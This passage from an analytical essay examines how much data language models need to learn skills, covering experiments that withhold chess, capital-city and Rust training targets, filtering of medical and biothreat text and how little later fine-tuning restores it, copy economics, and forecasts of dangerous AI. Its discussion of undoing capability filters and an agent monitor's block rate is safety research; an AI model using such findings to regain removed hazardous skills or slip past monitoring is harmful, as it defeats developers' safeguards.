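| Chess | Replying legally when the king is in check |
| Othello | Passing when there is no legal move |
| Molecules written as strings of characters | Writing the digit that closes a ring of atoms |
| Artificial languages made of brackets | Closing a bracket with the right type |
| Web text | Naming a country's capital |

In pretraining, each token is both input to the model and a target for it to predict. Marosi and Antal's method, target thinning, drops a chosen share of one skill's targets and leaves the text unchanged. For example, if a king move out of check is dropped as a target, a chess model still receives the move as input and can use it to predict the next moves, but the training program never adjusts the weights to make that king move more likely. About 7% of the targets in the chess data come from positions in check.

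The researchers then scored each model's competence on positions from games it hadn't trained on. For chess, they divided the probability the model gives to legal escapes from check by the total it gives to those escapes and to moves that leave the king under attack. A model that puts 60% on legal escapes and 20% on moves that leave the king under attack scores 0.75.

They compared models at equal background loss, which is the average error in predicting all the text outside the withheld skill. Otherwise, a large model with some of its targets missing might answer checks better than a small model with all of them, because it is better at chess in general. Two models with the same background loss are about equally good at the rest of the game, so a difference in how well they answer checks comes from the missing targets.

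Loss is measured in units called nats. A chess model with a loss of 2.8 nats typically assigns a probability of about 6% to the move the player made, and one with a loss of 1.85 nats assigns about 16%.

Models with 9.7 million weights that kept 10% of the targets reached a competence of 0.70 only after their background loss had fallen 0.40 nats further than a normal model's. By then, in the rest of chess, they gave the player's move about 1.5 times the probability that a normal model gave it at the same competence. Removing the same density of targets at random caused no delay, so a general shortage of training can't explain the delay.

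The delay hardly depended on model size. Between 9.7 million and 3 billion weights, it changed by at most 0.03 nats for each tenfold increase. In web text, Marosi and Antal used models of up to a billion weights to predict the delays of six skills at 7 billion, with an average error of 0.058 nats. A developer could therefore estimate the delay caused by a filter before training the expensive model.

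### What the rest of the corpus teaches

Let f be the share of the skill's targets that the developer keeps. At a given background loss, Marosi and Antal assume that the odds of a legal escape lie on a straight line between those of a model that kept every target and those of a model that kept none:

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

They define a quantity τ, which they call corpus support, by

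τ/(1 + τ) = odds(0)/odds(1)

It expresses what the rest of the corpus teaches in units of what the skill's own targets add. Dividing the first equation by odds(1) and substituting the second gives

odds(f)/odds(1) = f + (1 − f) · τ/(1 + τ) = (f + τ)/(1 + τ)

Effective supervision (τ) is the fraction of the normal model's odds that the thinned model reaches. In chess, τ fell from about 0.15 early in training, at 2.8 nats, to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats.

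| Targets kept (f) | Effective supervision at τ = 0.15 | Effective supervision at τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 39% | 31% |
| 10% | 22% | 11% |
| 0% | 13% | 1.5% |

For f = 0 the formula is τ/(1 + τ), so the first figure in the bottom row is 0.15/1.15, or about 13%, and the second is 0.015/1.015, or about 1.5%. If a normal model's odds of a legal escape are 20 to 1, 13% of those odds is 2.6 to 1, and 1.5% is 0.3 to 1, which is a probability of about 23%.

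During the drop from 13% to 1.5%, the model's odds of a legal escape, pooled over all the test positions, rose 1.5-fold, so the drop doesn't mean that the model forgot anything. The normal model's odds rose fivefold because it was also learning from the skill's own targets.

The formula is very accurate for chess. Marosi and Antal read τ from a model that had kept no targets, then predicted 15 models that had kept between 5% and 70%. The typical error was about 4% of the odds. For capitals in models with 7 billion weights, it was about 15%, less than the difference between two training runs that started from different random weights. For other skills, the formula needed an extra fitted parameter. Without it, the typical error ranged from about 30% of the odds to more than twofold for five of them, and was over fivefold for one bracket skill. The general idea holds in all five domains, but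 a developer couldn't assume the simple formula would work for a new skill.

Without the targets, a chess model with 64 million weights still mostly learned which replies to check were good, but it didn't learn that it had to reply. It put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king weren't in check, compared with 2% for a normal model. Among the legal replies, its top choice matched the player's move in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% for chance.

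These models had still read replies to check as part of the text, so Marosi and Antal also trained models on games with no checks. At the first check of a new game, the models trained without checks ranked the player's move first among the legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for normal models.

A harder test used pairs of boards on which the same two moves swap places, so that the legal move on one board is illegal on the other. A model that ignored the board and simply favoured common moves would get no pairs right. The models that had never seen a check preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest, compared with 93–97% for normal models.

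Much of this knowledge came from closely related positions. When the researchers also removed the targets for positions in which the king isn't in check but a careless move would expose it, corpus support fell by 63%. Removing targets for random groups of positions lowered it by 33% or 19%. A developer who wants a longer delay may therefore have to remove related material too, some of which will be useful for harmless purposes.

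### The price of adding the skill later

Marosi and Antal next restored the targets for chess models that had trained without them. They measured the acquisition cost, m/S, which here is the share of the from-scratch data that each model still needed to put 60% of its probability on legal replies.

Starting from the most advanced saved version of each model, training took at most 0.10–0.78% of the moves needed from scratch. In one set of runs, a model with 64 million weights needed about 270,000 moves, roughly 19,000 of which would have been replies to check, compared with about 110 million from scratch.

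The figure rises to 3.1–7.5% if the count includes the 50 steps used to restore the optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how far to adjust each weight. The optimizer relies on running averages from earlier steps, which the researchers had to rebuild because the saved files held only the weights. None of those 50 steps included a withheld target, so the lower range measures the data needed on the skill itself, and the higher one measures all the training after the restart. Someone who obtains only a model's weights would also have to run these steps, but wouldn't need any special data for them.

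Marosi and Antal tested whether a trained network would learn any new rule quickly, simply because it can already follow the notation and its weights are a good starting point for training. They scrambled the rule by swapping the label of each correct reply for another move's label, using the same swap every time. Models trained from scratch needed almost the same amount of data for both rules, but the saved models needed 2.4–16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the true one.

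This means general readiness explains only part of the saving. The models had also learned something about answering checks in particular, which didn't help them learn the scrambled rule. In one series of runs with the smallest model, training on the rest of chess cut the data needed to learn the true rule to about 0.8% of the amount needed from scratch. The scrambled rule still took about 10%, or 12.7 times as much data as the true rule.

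Comparison with a scrambled rule of equal difficulty would also be useful for many claims about learning from few examples, because it shows how much the reduction in examples needed depends on related knowledge.

The number of tokens needed to teach a missing skill also depends on how it went missing. Marosi and Antal taught some chess models to answer checks and then removed the skill, either by withdrawing the targets or by training the model against it. Models that had never been trained on the targets needed 5–20 times as many tokens to reach the level as models that had lost the skill, even when both started from the same score. On this evidence, leaving data out protects much better than trying to erase a skill afterwards.

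A real filter will miss some of the data, though. *Beyond Data Filtering* treats accurate labelling at scale as the main difficulty, and mentions a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. The missed 2% matters more as the model improves. With τ = 0.015, increasing f from 0 to 0.02 raises the effective supervision from 1.5% to 3.4%. In chess, models that had kept 3% of the targets later needed a quarter as much training as models that had kept none to reach the same level.

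### A wider gap that costs less to close

As a model improves, its withheld skill falls further behind a normal model's. As the loss fell from 2.6 to 1.8 nats, the odds of a chess model without targets fell by a further factor of four relative to a normal model's. But the amount of data needed to close this gap fell during training.

To relate the two, Marosi and Antal look at how well a normal model of the same size performs at the same background loss. They measure how far its score exceeds the chosen level in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds, and call the excess a surplus. Across 312 runs in chess, web text and molecules, a single line gives

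acquisition cost = 10^(−0.53 − 0.97 × surplus)

For a chosen level of 60%, this works out as follows.

| Score of a normal model at the same background loss | Surplus in logits | Acquisition cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 30% |
| 80% | 1 | 3% |
| 92% | 2 | 0.3% |

Individual runs typically differed from the line by a factor of about two. The slope also varied by domain. One logit of surplus reduced the data needed about tenfold in chess and web text but only fourfold in molecules.

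As models get better at chess, the gap in score between a normal model and one trained without examples of answering checks widens, but fewer added examples are needed to close it. Both changes have the same cause. A model that gets better at chess learns to track the pieces, the attacked squares and the strength of each move. A normal model combines this with its practice in answering checks, so its score rises quickly. A model without that practice still scores low, but it has learned most of what the skill requires, so the part it lacks is a smaller share of what it would have to learn from scratch.

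The change in the weights was also small. In the 64-million-weight models, the targets returned at one point in training changed the weights by about 1.5% of their size. When Marosi and Antal added this change to later versions of the same model without further training, each version reached about the target level.

A low test score is therefore a poor guide to how much data a developer would need to add the skill. Among 207 runs whose models all started with scores near the bottom, the starting score correctly identified which of two runs would need more data only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The surplus was right for 85% of pairs. A filtered model that fails a test completely could be close to passing it or very far away, which matters to anyone who forecasts from test scores.

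### Capitals and Rust at 7 billion weights

The same pattern appeared in the largest models. Marosi and Antal withheld the targets that name a country's capital from two models with 7 billion weights, then restored them starting from six different points in training. From the last three points, in order, one model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens it would have needed from scratch, and the other needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%. From the three earlier points, neither model reached the chosen level before the run ended. Teaching the last saved version a scrambled list of capitals took 12 times as many tokens as teaching it the true list, compared with 1.3 times as many when training from scratch.

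For another model of this size, the researchers removed whole documents about the programming language Rust from the training data, leaving 3% of the usual amount. The filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, and an unfiltered model 76%. When the researchers resumed training on unfiltered text, the filtered model closed half of this gap after 9.4 million tokens. The unfiltered model had needed 450 million tokens to reach the same accuracy from scratch, so the additional training took 2.1% as many.

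That percentage also depends on which data is counted. Rust makes up about 0.2% of the unfiltered text, so the 9.4 million tokens contained only about 21,000 tokens of Rust. But the filter had already let through about 259,000. In total, the model had trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had when it reached the same accuracy. The 2.1% figure covers only the data needed to finish learning Rust after the filter had let some through, so it would be too low for a model that had never seen the language.

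The ability to write working code took much longer to recover. Marosi and Antal gave both models 212 small programming tasks in Rust. At the start, 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled (were valid enough to run), compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After 126 million more tokens, the filtered model had reached only 20%, although it had regained half of its lost accuracy on terms long before. After 500 million tokens it reached 37%, while the unfiltered model, trained on the same extra text, was at 41%. Measuring recovery by word prediction can therefore greatly underestimate how much data a model needs to perform the task itself.

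### Filtered medicine and biology

Two earlier experiments filtered text closer to the subjects that worry developers. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text while trying to keep the rest of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous skills because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show them. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

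The best filter removed individual medical tokens rather than whole documents. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about a 30th. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but performed about as well as unfiltered models on subjects outside biology and medicine.

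Rathi and Radford found that filtering held back larger models more, but that larger models needed less later training on medical text, relative to their pretraining data, to catch up. Marosi and Antal put the amount needed at less than 0.2% of the pretraining data. Progress on the rest of the corpus widens the deficit and reduces the relative amount of later data needed to close it, as it did in chess. The two effects seem to conflict only if "effective" filtering means both that the deficit is large and that closing it takes a lot of data.

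O'Brien and colleagues worked at a larger scale, training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and tested the models on proxy knowledge, meaning facts that experts consider related to such threats but harmless in themselves. The filtered models did much worse on these questions, with no visible loss on unrelated subjects. They also resisted further training on up to about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

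The biology models could resist 300 million tokens and still follow the same trend as a model that regains much of a skill from a few thousand examples. Marosi and Antal point out that 300 million tokens is only 0.055% of the biology models' pretraining data. The upper limit of 0.2% from the medical experiment would come to 1.1 billion tokens for a model trained on 550 billion.

This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain the whole difference. The 300 million tokens were all on the subject, while the Rust model closed half its gap with about 21,000 tokens of Rust. The Rust that the filter let through may be part of the reason. Predicting Rust terms also draws on patterns found throughout the language, whereas answering the biology questions requires particular facts that additional text might not mention. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for such precise knowledge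 because it comes from few documents. Capitals are also precise facts and took little data to restore, but Marosi and Antal had left them in the text given to the model. Nobody has tested both kinds of skill with the same filter and the same measure, so the amount of data needed for a truly hazardous skill is unknown.

O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens isn't much training, and that someone who can train a model that much can probably train it more. They expect good data to be harder to get. The public collection they used, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would probably take more expertise to assemble.

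Filtering offers less protection when the information is in the prompt. The filtered biology models could answer questions about a passage they were given, although, as O'Brien and colleagues note, a person who has the passage could also read it. A search engine can supply such passages, so for a model that has one, the difficulty of changing the weights isn't the only thing that matters.

Applying these results to a frontier model is a long extrapolation. Marosi and Antal's models with 7 billion weights were trained on fewer than 4 billion tokens, while recent open models are trained on trillions. Most of the withheld skills were also a single rule, a set of facts or one language, whereas attacking a computer network combines many skills. One of the chess experiments suggests that a model may not combine skills in this way. Training a model on about 3,000 replies to checks by a knight, which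 a player can't block, raised its probability of a legal reply to such checks from 57% to 90%. Where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 39% to 35%.

Larger models might need less data for each part. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the benefit of filtering grew with model size. They warn that it could shrink again in models capable enough to learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses, or from examples in the prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights.

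## Spreading the cost over many skills and many copies

A developer who restores a missing skill to one model can copy the new weights onto as many machines as she has without training each copy on the extra examples, whereas a chess teacher has to start again with each pupil. The extra examples can therefore be divided across all the copies, which is a separate calculation from dividing the pretraining corpus across many skills.

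### How many skills repay the pretraining

Suppose a developer wants K skills. Without pretraining, she needs S tokens of task data for each, or KS in total. With pretraining, she needs P + Km. The two totals are equal when

K = P/(S − m)

The denominator, S − m, is the effective data transferred. Hernandez and colleagues used a text corpus of 2.4×10^10 characters, and their formula gives a saving of about 1.4×10^8 characters for a model with 40 million weights and 3×10^5 characters of Python. Dividing the corpus by the saving gives about 170 skills, though they don't do this calculation. With the saving they read from their graph, about 3×10^8 characters, the result is about 80.

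These numbers are based on the assumption that every skill gains as much from the corpus as Python, the only one Hernandez and colleagues tested. Some skills gain far less. When Zeng and colleagues taught a model to add zero, pretraining on filtered text reduced the number of training examples it needed by perhaps a thousand short sums.

The calculation also assumes that without pretraining, a developer would train a separate new network for each skill. The developer could instead train one network on all the task data, and learning one skill would then help with related ones. Pretraining would therefore save less data, and it would take more skills to offset the data used in pretraining.

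The calculation treats a character of web text as equal to a character of task data. Task data usually costs more to collect, however, which lowers the number of skills needed to recover the cost of the corpus. If it costs ten times as much per character, 17 skills are enough. If it costs 170 times as much, one skill is enough. Hernandez and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube as a case where the task data was far more expensive than the pretraining data. The expert-written tasks that developers now buy are probably another.

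The result also changes with the size of the model and the corpus. For a model of GPT-3's size with the same amount of Python, the formula gives a saving of about 3.4 billion characters. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens are roughly 1.2 trillion characters, so the break-even point would be about 350 skills. Extending the formula to a model this large again gives only a rough answer.

Even once pretraining has saved as much data as it used, the amount behind each skill isn't negligible. At 170 skills, each skill's share of the corpus is still 140 million characters, about 470 times the 300,000 characters of Python.

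### How many copies match a person

Dividing by skills spreads only the pretraining, because each skill still needs its own m. Dividing by copies spreads the adaptation data too. If a developer runs n copies of a model that has learned a skill, the data behind each competent copy is

(P + m)/n

The data needed per person stays the same however many people learn a skill. Each new practitioner has to grow up and then practise, so a thousand surgeons need a thousand upbringings and a thousand medical educations.

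Patel's estimates of training data and lifetime language give a second break-even point. If a model is pretrained on 10^13 to 10^14 tokens and a person takes in 2×10^8 tokens over a lifetime, the model's data per copy falls to the human level at 50,000 to 500,000 copies. This range again comes from simple division, and Patel does not report it. It counts only language and ignores m and the person's practice, which are small by comparison.

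| Copies (n) | Tokens per copy, if P is 10 trillion | Tokens per copy, if P is 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 30,000 | 333 million | 3.3 billion |
| 50,000 | 200 million | 2 billion |
| 500,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| 7 million | 1.4 million | 14 million |

The row for 30,000 copies matches a figure Anthropic released in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. This count is slightly below the break-even point for the smaller corpus and far below the one for the larger corpus, but it excludes all use by Anthropic's customers.

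The row for 7 million comes from a much broader estimate. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, and converted those tokens into working days in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million people. On programming tasks, however, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which would make it equal to only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, they settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

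Even the bottom of that interval is well above 50,000. But the estimate covers only tasks the model can already do, so it doesn't mean the model could replace 7 million employees. It measures the amount of work done rather than the number of copies running, which makes it the better figure for this comparison, since one fast copy may do the work of several people.

The comparison is still too favourable to the model because it leaves out how long each learner stays in use. A person may practise for forty years, while developers often replace a model within a year. If each replacement needed a full new pretraining run, matching a person's data per year of work would take 40 times as many copies, or 2 to 20 million. Seven million copies is within that range, so it's uncertain whether a leading model matches people on this stricter count.

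### Why a wasteful learner can be worth training

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel accepts that models learn very inefficiently but asks why that matters. He imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub, the code-sharing website, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train this person, who would be old before finishing and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do all that reading because its developer can run huge numbers of chips at once. The cost is then "amortized across billions of sessions", so even extremely inefficient training can make money.

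At the high end of the prices given earlier, 1,000 tasks for the support-desk skill and the computation to practise them would cost about $4.4 million, excluding pretraining. That is $44,000 per session over a hundred sessions, $4.40 over a million, and less than half a cent over a billion.

The argument therefore works best for common tasks, and Patel says that much of what accountants, analysts and software engineers do is common. He is more doubtful about jobs that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data, because a developer can't prepare the model for them in advance. He counts software engineering among these jobs and says he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than now.

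His reasoning about profit is sound, but it doesn't show that the model is a better learner. It explains why developers have been able to earn money without better learning methods, so rising revenue is weak evidence that they have found any.

Copying also changes how much training is worth paying for. In Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) work this out with T for the computation used to train a model and I for the computation used to run it. They make two assumptions about output:

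- With the same model, doubling I doubles output, because the developer can run twice as many copies.
- A developer who divides T by some factor x can keep output the same by multiplying I by x^c. For example, a less thoroughly trained model may need several attempts at a problem that a better one solves immediately.

Choosing x = T in the second assumption reduces the training computation to 1 and raises the running computation to I·T^c. By the first assumption, output is then proportional to

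I · T^c

Earlier Epoch estimates put c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. A developer who gets twice as many chips can double both T and I, which multiplies output by 2^(1+c), or fourfold if c is 1 and about 2.8-fold if c is 0.5. Output more than doubles because she has twice as much computing power for running copies and each copy makes better use of it.

Human economies have a related advantage, since doubling the number of researchers can lead to better methods for everyone. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI can gain from both research and copying, while nobody can copy a trained worker.

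The formula also complicates dividing by n. With a fixed total of chips, output is highest when training gets a share c/(1 + c) of them, which is half when c is 1. So a developer who expects to run more copies should also spend more on training. The training data per copy falls towards zero only if she keeps using the same model, but she has good reason to put the savings into a larger training run for the next one.

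Erdil and Besiroglu describe several limits to this result. In practice, developers can trade training against running only over a few orders of magnitude. Returns can keep increasing despite this limit if T and I grow together, but the increase must eventually stop because producing a token always takes a minimum amount of computation. Prices may also fall as output grows. The assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much is also doubtful when they all work on one problem and repeat each other's work.

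### Pooling what the copies learn

Besides using what the model already knows, copies can learn together, as Hinton (2023) describes in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*. Thousands of identical copies each process different data and compute how their weights should change. The training program averages these changes and applies the result to all the copies, so every copy gains from data that only one of them processed. Hinton gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

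Hinton contrasts this with learning in a brain, or in a computer built from analog parts. Such a learner relies on the peculiarities of its own hardware, so its connection strengths would be useless in different hardware. Its knowledge is lost when the hardware fails, unless a younger learner has picked it up by imitating the older one's outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process".

Pooling experience across copies of a model shortens the time needed to learn, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data used. If 1,000 copies of a driving model each practise for 20 hours, the shared model learns from 20,000 hours of driving in less than a day. A teenager who practises for 20 hours learns from a thousandth of that data, though the two would seem to learn equally fast if we compared only elapsed time.

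In an interview quoted on CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. At 2,000 words an hour and about 4 bits a word, a person would have to talk for more than 10,000 years to pass on that much. As with signals from the eye, counting raw bits overstates the difference, because weight changes can take up a lot of space but contain little new information.

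The method also requires identical copies. Two models that started from different random weights may store the same skill in different places, and averaging them could ruin both. Developers use pooling during training, when they control all the copies. Copies working for customers normally keep their weights fixed, so a million conversations don't automatically teach the model anything. Denain and colleagues think millions of digital workers could learn missing skills very quickly if they learned from their work and shared the results, but they describe this as a possibility.

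### Running costs

A developer pays for training once but pays for computation every time someone uses the model. If training costs F, each use costs r, and people use the model u times, the average cost of a use is

F/u + r

The teaching cost per session shrinks as use grows, but the cost of running the model for each session doesn't. At the token price used earlier, each support-desk session costs about $1.50 to run. After about 3 million sessions, the developer has spent more on running the model than the $4.4 million spent on teaching it the skill. From then on, even free training data would lower the average cost per session by less than half.

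Toby Ord, who estimated how little information each reinforcement learning attempt provides, argues that these costs are becoming more important. Reinforcement learning improves a model partly by making it better at a given length of reasoning and partly by letting it use longer reasoning well. Ord separated the two effects and found that longer reasoning provided 15 of the 24 percentage points of improvement (63%) on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On a set of practice questions for a mathematics competition, it provided 45 of 49 points (92%). He cautions that scores can't exceed 100%, which distorts the second ratio.

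If most of the gain comes from longer reasoning, the user pays for that reasoning again with every question. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord concludes that most future gains from reinforcement learning will require models to use orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which introduces his essays, reports his suggestion that the dollar cost of agents' longer tasks may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks.

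Epoch AI accepts in its reply that longer reasoning adds to the cost of each use and that having more users doesn't spread this cost, but disputes how long it will stay high. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to answer roughly 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of a little over fivefold a year.

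Epoch estimates very roughly that the general trend is for the price of a given task to fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Some of that fall may be misleading, though. Developers often lower prices by training a small model to imitate a larger one, and Epoch notes that such models tend to do better on benchmarks than in less familiar situations. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as general agents, however they are trained.

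Ord and Epoch are mostly describing different costs. Ord's argument is about the newest abilities, which can keep getting more expensive even while every older ability gets cheaper. Someone who always wants the best available model may therefore never see their costs fall.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if a model needs more computation per use to perform well, each copy takes up more chips and a developer can run fewer at once. If the average digital worker needed 100 times as much computation, OpenAI could run 70,000 instead of 7 million, which is near the bottom of the range in which the data per copy matches a person's.

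Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* says that the capacity for running agents still grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity was therefore doing about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

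### Knowledge that stays in one place

Much of what makes an employee useful is knowledge that applies only to her workplace, such as which supplier is always late, why an old program has a strange exception in it, and who has to approve a refund. No public corpus contains this knowledge, and a copy of the model that learns it at one company has learned little that would help at another.

If w is the data a copy needs about its own workplace, the data per copy becomes

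(P + m)/n + w

With 7 million copies and a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the first part is 1.4 million tokens. A large company's manuals and records could easily exceed that, so w could be the larger part. Copies in the same company can share w, but making more copies for other companies doesn't reduce it. People need this knowledge too, so w isn't a weakness specific to models. The difference between people and models is then mainly how much data each needs to learn an unfamiliar workplace, which is the marginal question again.

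Some evidence from programming suggests that this knowledge still matters. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent and found that agents weren't replacing expertise in the subject of the work. The agent could do more good work for people who understood the subject better. This finding covers professional as well as local knowledge, and it comes from a company studying its own product, but it fits the idea that the user supplies part of w.

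The easiest way to supply the rest is to put it in the prompt, but the next session starts without it. According to Workday's account of a public conversation, Hinton thinks today's models lack "fast weights", connections that would change quickly during use and then fade, as some connections in the brain do.

A program can save what one copy of a model has learned as notes and give them to other copies. This keeps the knowledge, but the model has to process the notes again in every session that uses them. The Kalamang model needed 18,300 tokens of translated examples, so using them in a million sessions would mean processing 18.3 billion tokens. The notes may also leave out something a later copy needs.

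Training the knowledge into the shared weights avoids repeated reading, but the model may learn it less well, as Han and McClelland's fine-tuned models did with the invented chess ranking. Training on one customer's records also risks revealing them to another, so many companies have good reason to refuse permission.

### Shared gaps and errors

Copies of a model have identical weights, so they share the same flaws. If three people who trained separately each miss a fault 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. But if a model never learned to recognise the fault, then when one copy misses it, the other two could nearly always miss it as well. It therefore makes sense to count copies as separate practitioners when measuring how much work they can do, but not when relying on them to check each other's work.

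Copies don't always give the same answer, because they choose tokens partly at random and may have different prompts. Repeated attempts can therefore catch an occasional mistake, but they help much less when the model never learned a rule. A thousand copies of the chess model that never learned it had to get out of check would all lack that rule.

At scale, rare problems also occur often. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitor examined more than 1 billion decisions by agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. An employee who went wrong that rarely might never attract attention, but here the rate amounts to more than 21,000 blocked actions in a month. The report doesn't specify how many of these actions had a common cause or would have done harm.

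A developer who retrains a model can replace every copy she runs, so a correction can spread as widely as a mistake. But copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded keep the same gaps and skills.

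## Choosing the count for a forecast of dangerous competence

Copying matters only once some model has a skill worth copying. According to one sceptical argument, current methods will never get that far with dangerous skills because they learn too slowly:

- Current methods need far more data than a person does to learn a skill.
- A system has to learn new things quickly to be dangerous.
- Current methods therefore won't produce dangerous systems.

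Yarrow Bouchard makes a similar case on the Effective Altruism Forum about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer program that could do everything a person can do. Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, so a large set of slowly learned skills doesn't qualify. Bouchard puts the chance that anyone builds AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand.

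### Does danger require fast learning?

The claim about data is true if the count includes all of a model's training. Bouchard's example is AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program. A professional who reached the top at 35, after playing 16 hours a day since birth, would have played for a total of 23 years. AlphaStar played against itself for 60,000 years by Bouchard's figure, more than 2,500 times as long, or for 13,300 years by Knoche's, nearly 600 times as long. The comparison is fairer than most because the 23 years include every waking hour of the player's life.

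But AlphaStar had no general pretraining, so the ratio reflects all the data it used to learn a single skill. The amount of data a pretrained model needs to learn one more skill varies widely. GPT-6 Astra needed about as few actions as a person in each new puzzle game, though it may have practised on similar games. GLM 4.6 made 16,000 attempts at support-desk tasks and still failed most of the test.

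The claim that a dangerous system must learn quickly is weaker, because an attack does the same damage however much practice the model needed. If a developer can afford the practice, the model can learn slowly before anyone uses it, and every copy then starts with the skill.

Forethought expects this to happen in AI research. It predicts that AI systems will match human researchers while still learning less efficiently. They can do this because they can train on millions of posts about today's methods and billions of lines of code. They would be at a disadvantage later, when they invent a technique that nobody has written about. People can learn a new idea from one paper, but a model might need many examples, which it would first have to write. Forethought calls this extra work a "paradigm tax". It would be surprised if this and a related limit on data quality more than doubled the time that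 a burst of automated research takes, though that is a judgement and not a measurement.

Slow learning does affect the date, because a method that needs more data also needs more computation, and developers may have to wait until they can afford it. Bouchard thinks they would wait indefinitely, and cites Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a good reason to doubt that developers can teach a model every human skill by adding attempts, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they can teach it one dangerous skill, which might need only a few thousand tasks.

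### Learning in the middle of a task

The sceptic's argument is strongest for situations that nobody trained the model for. Bouchard reports a conjecture among top StarCraft players about why AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings. Each region had only about 200 players at the highest level, so the same people played it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. AlphaStar's weights were fixed, so it couldn't learn from them. Bouchard thinks a program like this would have the advantage over a person in five games at one sitting, but the person would have it in a hundred games over a month.

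The same could be true of a network attack. If the attack takes an hour, the defenders may not react in time, and practice beforehand could be enough. Over months, though, they can change passwords, close the route the attacker used and look for the attacker's habits, and a developer can't collect examples of responses that the defenders haven't thought of yet. On this version of the argument, forecasters should expect dangerous competence in short attacks well before they expect it in long campaigns, or in acting for months outside human control.

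A model with fixed weights can still adapt through its prompt, as Astra did in the puzzle games. Those games don't change their rules to defeat the player, though, so the result is only partial evidence that a model could adapt to an opponent who does. Copying also reduces the need to adapt. An attacker with a thousand copies of a model can send them against a thousand networks and abandon the networks whose defenders respond well.

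Byrnes raises a further difficulty with stating the argument in terms of sample efficiency. People often do things that nobody has done before, and then there are no samples to count. Developers would also approach a new job differently from people. To prepare an AI to run a restaurant, for example, a developer might gather emails and files from many restaurant owners or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in, which no owner has ever had to do. Byrnes thinks such projects are often slow, expensive or impossible. One reply is that people would also benefit from making their own practice material, and would do it far more often if one person's learning could serve everyone.

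### Bouchard and Byrnes on the same gap

Bouchard and Byrnes agree, as Knoche points out, that current methods lack something fundamental, but they draw opposite conclusions about risk. Bouchard thinks AGI is far away because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes expects someone to close it eventually, and thinks the resulting AGI will arrive suddenly and be cheap and dangerous.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes uses the human brain as proof that a much better learning algorithm exists. He guesses that it could reach human level after training on a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. He thinks that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. Tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system, and watching the largest data centres would help only slightly.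 He roughly guesses that AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

The gap alone supports neither conclusion about risk. It may show that a method is missing, but not how long the method will take to find or how much computation it will need. Bouchard also has to assume that the discovery is far off, and Byrnes has to assume that the brain does little computation, a view he defends in other essays.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* addresses the delay after a discovery. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. If someone found a better method in 2030, any leading developer willing to bet on it could use chips they already had, so the method could spread quickly even if Byrnes is wrong about the graphics card. A forecaster who expects a new method in 2040 therefore shouldn't add another decade for scaling it up, though this doesn't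 make an early discovery more likely.

### Which count answers which question

Much of the disagreement comes from using one count to answer several questions.

| Question | Count to use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
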